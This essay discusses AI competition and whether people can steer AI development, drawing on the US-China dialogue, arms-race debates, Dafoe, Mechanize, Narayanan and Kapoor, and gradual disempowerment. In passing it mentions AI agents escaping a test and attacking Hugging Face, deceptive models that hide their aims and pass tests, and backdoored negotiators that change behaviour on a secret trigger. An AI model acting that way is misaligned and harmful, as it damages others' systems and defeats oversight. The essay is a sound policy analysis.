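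If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack. An incident channel could prevent that mistake by letting officials in Washington explain quickly. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. McGuire thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

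Better communication can make rivalry less dangerous without making it less intense. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but kept building long-range nuclear weapons, and they did not agree to limit them until 1972. The AI dialogue similarly leaves both participants as free as before to develop more powerful models.

### Whether it is an arms race

Many politicians describe this rivalry as a race. The Trump administration called its AI strategy of July 2025 "Winning the Race". Political scientists usually reserve the term "arms race" for cases in which states build up their forces unusually fast in response to one another. In a 2021 article, "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that military AI did not fit this definition, noting that the United States was spending less than 1 per cent of its defence budget on AI. He compared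 AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which countries compete to adopt throughout their armed forces and economies.

Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes America's economic rise to how widely its factories adopted new machinery, which depended on large numbers of ordinary engineers. China's government also seems to consider adoption important. In August 2025, it set a target of 70 per cent use of AI agents and devices in key areas by 2027.

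If the competition is mainly over adopting AI, developers and governments have more freedom than talk of a race suggests. Hospitals and factories take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so a six-week delay in releasing a model would make little difference to a country's strength. Scharre still warned that armed forces might deploy systems without testing them properly because they feared that a rival would deploy theirs first. A state can therefore neglect safety to keep up with a rival even when neither is increasing its military spending.

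His argument is weaker for the most capable models of 2026 than it was for the military systems of 2021. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A government could use agents like these against an enemy's networks without first changing how its factories or army work. And if AI comes to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing.

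Talk of a race can also help to create one. American officials worry more about Chinese AI companies than British ones, much as Wendt observed of nuclear missiles. An official who believes that second place means defeat will see any delay as a danger, and officials in the other capital may draw the same conclusion from her actions. Budgets could help to show whether the two governments are in an arms race or a contest over adoption. In an arms race, each government's military spending on AI should jump after the other makes an advance, whereas in a contest over adoption more of the money should go to power stations, worker training and ordinary software.

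## What can be steered in AI development

A government that believes it is in an arms race still has many decisions to make about AI. For example, competition may ensure that someone builds an AI agent that can break into computer networks, but people might still affect when that happens, who does it first, and whether tools for repairing software are ready beforehand. They might also affect how well the developer confines the agent during tests, and who may use it afterwards. Writers who disagree about whether anyone can steer AI often have different parts of this list in mind.

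### The stream and the valley

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which still reaches the valley floor if people put barriers in its way. All three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

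Like Ogburn and Thomas a century earlier, Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. But GPT-4 is a single case, and some inventions take much longer to appear after they become possible. Weavers could have made the flying shuttle centuries before it was invented.

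Their other evidence is that Aztec Mexico and Spain, after 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, tax officials and the number zero, though Spain had learned of zero from Arab mathematicians, who had learned of it from India. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago doubts that a lack of draught animals explains why the Aztecs had wheeled toys but no carts, since a person can push a wheelbarrow.

Barnett and colleagues also try to explain why people have declined some technologies. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal and gas generated electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation without it is weak evidence of restraint. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology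 will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

This conclusion is close to Dafoe's theory and much narrower than the comparison with a stream. Drago calls it unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people did without was never decisive. He is right if they judge a technology's advantage by whether people adopted it, but they could avoid the problem by estimating the advantage beforehand. His counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete on price. This shows that people can change which technology matures first. But solar panels and coal both supply electricity, so the case falls under the exception Barnett and colleagues already make for technologies with substitutes.

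Competition may have made it very likely that someone would build nuclear weapons, but far fewer countries have them today than Kennedy feared.

The founders of Mechanize also think the timing of a technology can change. They concede that governments may be able to delay one, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". But speeding a technology up is easier than slowing it down, because a single company can bring it forward, while a delay works only if every company near the frontier takes part. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the design behind today's language models and that OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer, but they do not show that anyone could have prevented it.

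### From better tools to full automation

Barnett and colleagues infer from this history that machines will eventually do virtually every job. They argue that even a better vacuum cleaner needs someone in the room to use it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Suppose a project takes a firm 100 hours, and AI does 95 hours of that work almost instantly, leaving a person five hours of checking. The firm now finishes 20 times as fast, but better AI can't speed it up further while the checking still takes five hours. A rival that drops the checking escapes this limit, so the temptation to remove the last people grows as AI improves.

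That gives firms a reason to remove people, but governments need not allow it. If the law requires a pharmacist to approve every prescription, no pharmacy chain in that country can gain by removing its pharmacists. Foreign competition matters more in software or weapons, where a country with stricter rules could lose customers or be defeated in a war. Barnett has also suggested that some people will keep working in jobs where customers prefer a human, perhaps in childcare.

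Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that the Mechanize essay treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. He thinks the long-run trend is towards more deliberate collective action, and that a civilisation capable of this could choose among the technologies open to it. In his view, people building tools for coordination are now racing against people building technology that makes human labour worthless.

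This is a good objection to the comparison with a stream, since people, unlike water, can sometimes agree to stop, but it is weaker as a forecast. The United States and the Soviet Union took 27 years from the first atomic bomb to their first limits on long-range missiles, and those limits have now lapsed. If AI changes the economy within ten or twenty years, humanity's ability to cooperate may grow too slowly to keep up.

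### Seatbelts and alignment

Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks people can steer some aspects of AI development, but he also has a stake in the industry's future. He told 80,000 Hours that social systems can counteract people's efforts to change them, and gave the example of Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to roughly their pre-war paths within about a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. He therefore advises people to look for places where their efforts will have lasting effects.

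He thinks one such place is among the people who make decisions at critical moments. He joined DeepMind partly to advise its founders, because he believes the ideas and character of the people involved can matter a great deal. This fits his theory if competition determines what survives over decades but a few people can still decide what happens in a given year. However, this belief also justifies his own career, and DeepMind's executives still have to worry about what OpenAI will do.

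People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Big Think describes a version by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wants to accelerate defensive and decentralised technology in particular. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which needs neither an engine nor a car, so in principle people could have had it ready when cars began to spread, rather than decades later.

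Some pilots wore seat belts before the First World War. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore them. Use rose after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984, and eventually reached about nine in ten. The invention was available early, and most of the delay came from carmakers, drivers and legislators. Someone who wanted to save lives in 1930 might have achieved more by campaigning for a law than by designing a better belt.

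Dafoe also has two doubts about differential development. A person must first identify two workable paths, including one that nobody else is already taking. Investors would pay well for such knowledge, so it is probably scarce. The person must then foresee where each path leads, including the later inventions it will make possible and their side effects. People have rarely managed this even for a single technology.

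AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, may avoid the second difficulty, because almost everyone wants systems to behave as intended. Dafoe worries instead that companies might have developed some alignment methods anyway. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on this method, which then helped turn language models into useful products. Dafoe suggested that without any investment in safety, such methods might have arrived two years later, when companies needed them to sell their assistants.

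Two years is a guess, but it is possible to work out what such a delay would mean. Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in year C, and the market will supply a safeguard in a later year S. People are then exposed to the danger for S − C years. If safety researchers bring the safeguard forward by a years, but their work also brings the capability forward by b years, and the safeguard still comes second, the exposure becomes

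(S − a) − (C − b) = (S − C) − (a − b).

With a = 2 and b = 0, people are exposed for two fewer years. With a = 2 and b = 2, they gain nothing, which is why some critics think human feedback may have done no good or even some harm. Bringing the safeguard forward also does not reduce exposure if the market would have produced it before the danger appeared.

Dafoe still considers alignment research a very good investment, and would focus it on problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve in time, such as a model that hides its real aims. A chatbot that insults customers loses sales at once, but a deceptive one could pass every ordinary test and sell well. The 2026 pauses fit this distinction, because OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their models had visibly misbehaved.

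He applies the same reasoning to AI that helps rivals cooperate. Two governments might each put an AI negotiator into the same sealed computer, which could report only an agreement or a failure to agree. Each could then tell its negotiator things it would never tell the other side. This could ease the trade-off between transparency and security that hampers arms control, and it is a concrete example of the coordination tools Kulveit hopes for. But a developer can train a model to change its behaviour completely when it receives a secret signal, so each government would have to trust that the other's negotiator had no such trigger.

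### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can steer much more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform economies over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them, and changing organisations and laws to make them productive. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention does not produce equally fast social change.

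Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories had to change their layout and train workers differently. With AI, flaws in products can also delay productivity gains. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

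Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them.

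They conclude that the best opportunities to steer AI come at deployment, when safeguards, professional standards, liability and regulation can shape how people use it. They put less weight on whether and when a company develops a capability, because they think benefits and harms come mainly from deployment. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that people have "a lot of collective agency" over how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy.

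*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses "technological determinism" to mean the belief that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would overcome every obstacle and transform society by itself. Dafoe does not hold this belief, and his theory could be true even if AI spread slowly. For decades any farmer could refuse a tractor, yet horses still disappeared from all but a few farms. Slow diffusion gives people time to make rules, but it does not remove the pressure that makes rules hard to keep. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic makes the related point that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

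### The pace of AI in 2026

Events in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that harm comes mainly from deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had sold them or reorganized a workplace around them. Rules for how hospitals and employers use AI would not have prevented the attack. The attack is a reason to regulate development as well, at least for systems that can act on other people's computers.

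The evidence on AI research is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework applies unless this happens. METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that recursive self-improvement may be getting closer. But Kapoor and colleagues think AI is improving much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers produced by AI agents. Those papers came from only two case studies, so they show what agents could not do reliably in mid-2026 but little about what agents will be able to do in 2028.

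The figures for AI use date from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show conclusively how quickly it is spreading now. Companies that develop AI are unusual users because they understand the technology and can often run automatic checks on the code AI writes. AI could therefore speed up its own development while hospitals change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about most workplaces but wrong about AI companies, where a sudden change would matter most to their theory. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation, STABL, that will study AI self-improvement and how quickly AI spreads.

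If capabilities keep spreading, governments must decide whether to contain them or prepare for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues for preparation because containment depends on a single barrier, while resilience measures, such as repairing software and improving disease surveillance, spread defences across society. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* recommends using "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. These periods may be short. If free models trail the best ones by only a few months, a hospital that replaces its computers every five years will not be ready in time.

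### Losing the means to steer

All these proposals assume that people will keep enough power to carry them out. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argued that people might lose this power without any AI seizing control. Like Dafoe, they think institutions have paid attention to ordinary people partly because they needed workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.

If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people. A company that refuses may lose business, and a government that protects jobs may collect less tax than its rivals. As people contribute less, their strikes, boycotts and threats to leave become less effective. People's loss of influence in one area then worsens their losses in others. Firms that no longer depend on workers can spend more on lobbying, for example, and a government funded by taxes from those firms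 has less reason to resist them.

The same competition that makes people adopt AI could remove their ability to regulate it later. This goes further than ordinary value erosion, because people would also lose the power to change the rules and recover what they had given up. Safeguards on each model would not be enough to prevent this, because every system might do exactly what its owner asked.

Barnett once described a similar future as a serious danger. He now objects mainly to AI taking power by force and thinks a peaceful, voluntary transfer would probably be good or at least neutral. He expects so much wealth that welfare payments, dividends and gifts could easily support everyone. But the people who control the wealth would have to be willing to share it, and under Kulveit's mechanism they would have less reason to. Barnett's earlier account contains an objection that is harder for Kulveit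 to answer. If AI remains honest and useful during the change, people could ask it to predict the loss of their influence and help them prevent it.

Others think ordinary people owed their power more to their value as soldiers than as workers, because rulers needed peasants' labour for thousands of years and still treated them badly. On this view, ordinary people gained power when firearms made mass armies effective, and they will lose it if autonomous weapons make those armies useless. Kulveit answers that rulers can turn one form of power into another, as when a government with oil revenue hires mercenaries. This makes the theory broader but harder to test, because almost any loss of influence could then count as evidence for it.

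Taxes offer one way to test Kulveit's mechanism. Roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries comes from personal income taxes and social contributions, which fall mostly on wages. The mechanism will look more likely if that share falls sharply and governments become less responsive to voters, and less likely if governments tax AI companies heavily and voters keep control of the money. A country could give citizens a legal claim on profits from AI while it still needs their work and their votes.

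### Whether talk of a race causes one

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that there was little evidence of China's government racing the United States to superintelligence. He warned that Americans who insisted there was a race could help create one, because their policies would give China a reason to join in. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a contrasting warning, that reformers with a naive picture of what is possible will waste their effort.

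Domingos and Han's race game shows that both warnings can be right under different conditions. Changing what people say about the race would achieve nothing if a company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. But if the company does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, talk that changes its expectations can change the outcome.

The game is idealised, but the distinction applies more widely. Anthropic weakened its safety policy partly because it expected competitors to carry on without strong protections, so expectations affect what developers do. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strongest where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. It is weaker where one side would gain by going ahead even against a cautious rival, because reassurance would then make cheating more attractive.

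The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may miss a chance to reach an agreement and provoke the rivalry it fears. One that overlooks a real race may hold back alone and lose influence over what happens next. A government could look for evidence of a race by proposing a limit on AI development that both sides can check. A refusal would be a sign that the rival means to race, but a country that is behind may also refuse because the limit would keep it behind. China refuses limits on nuclear warheads for this reason.
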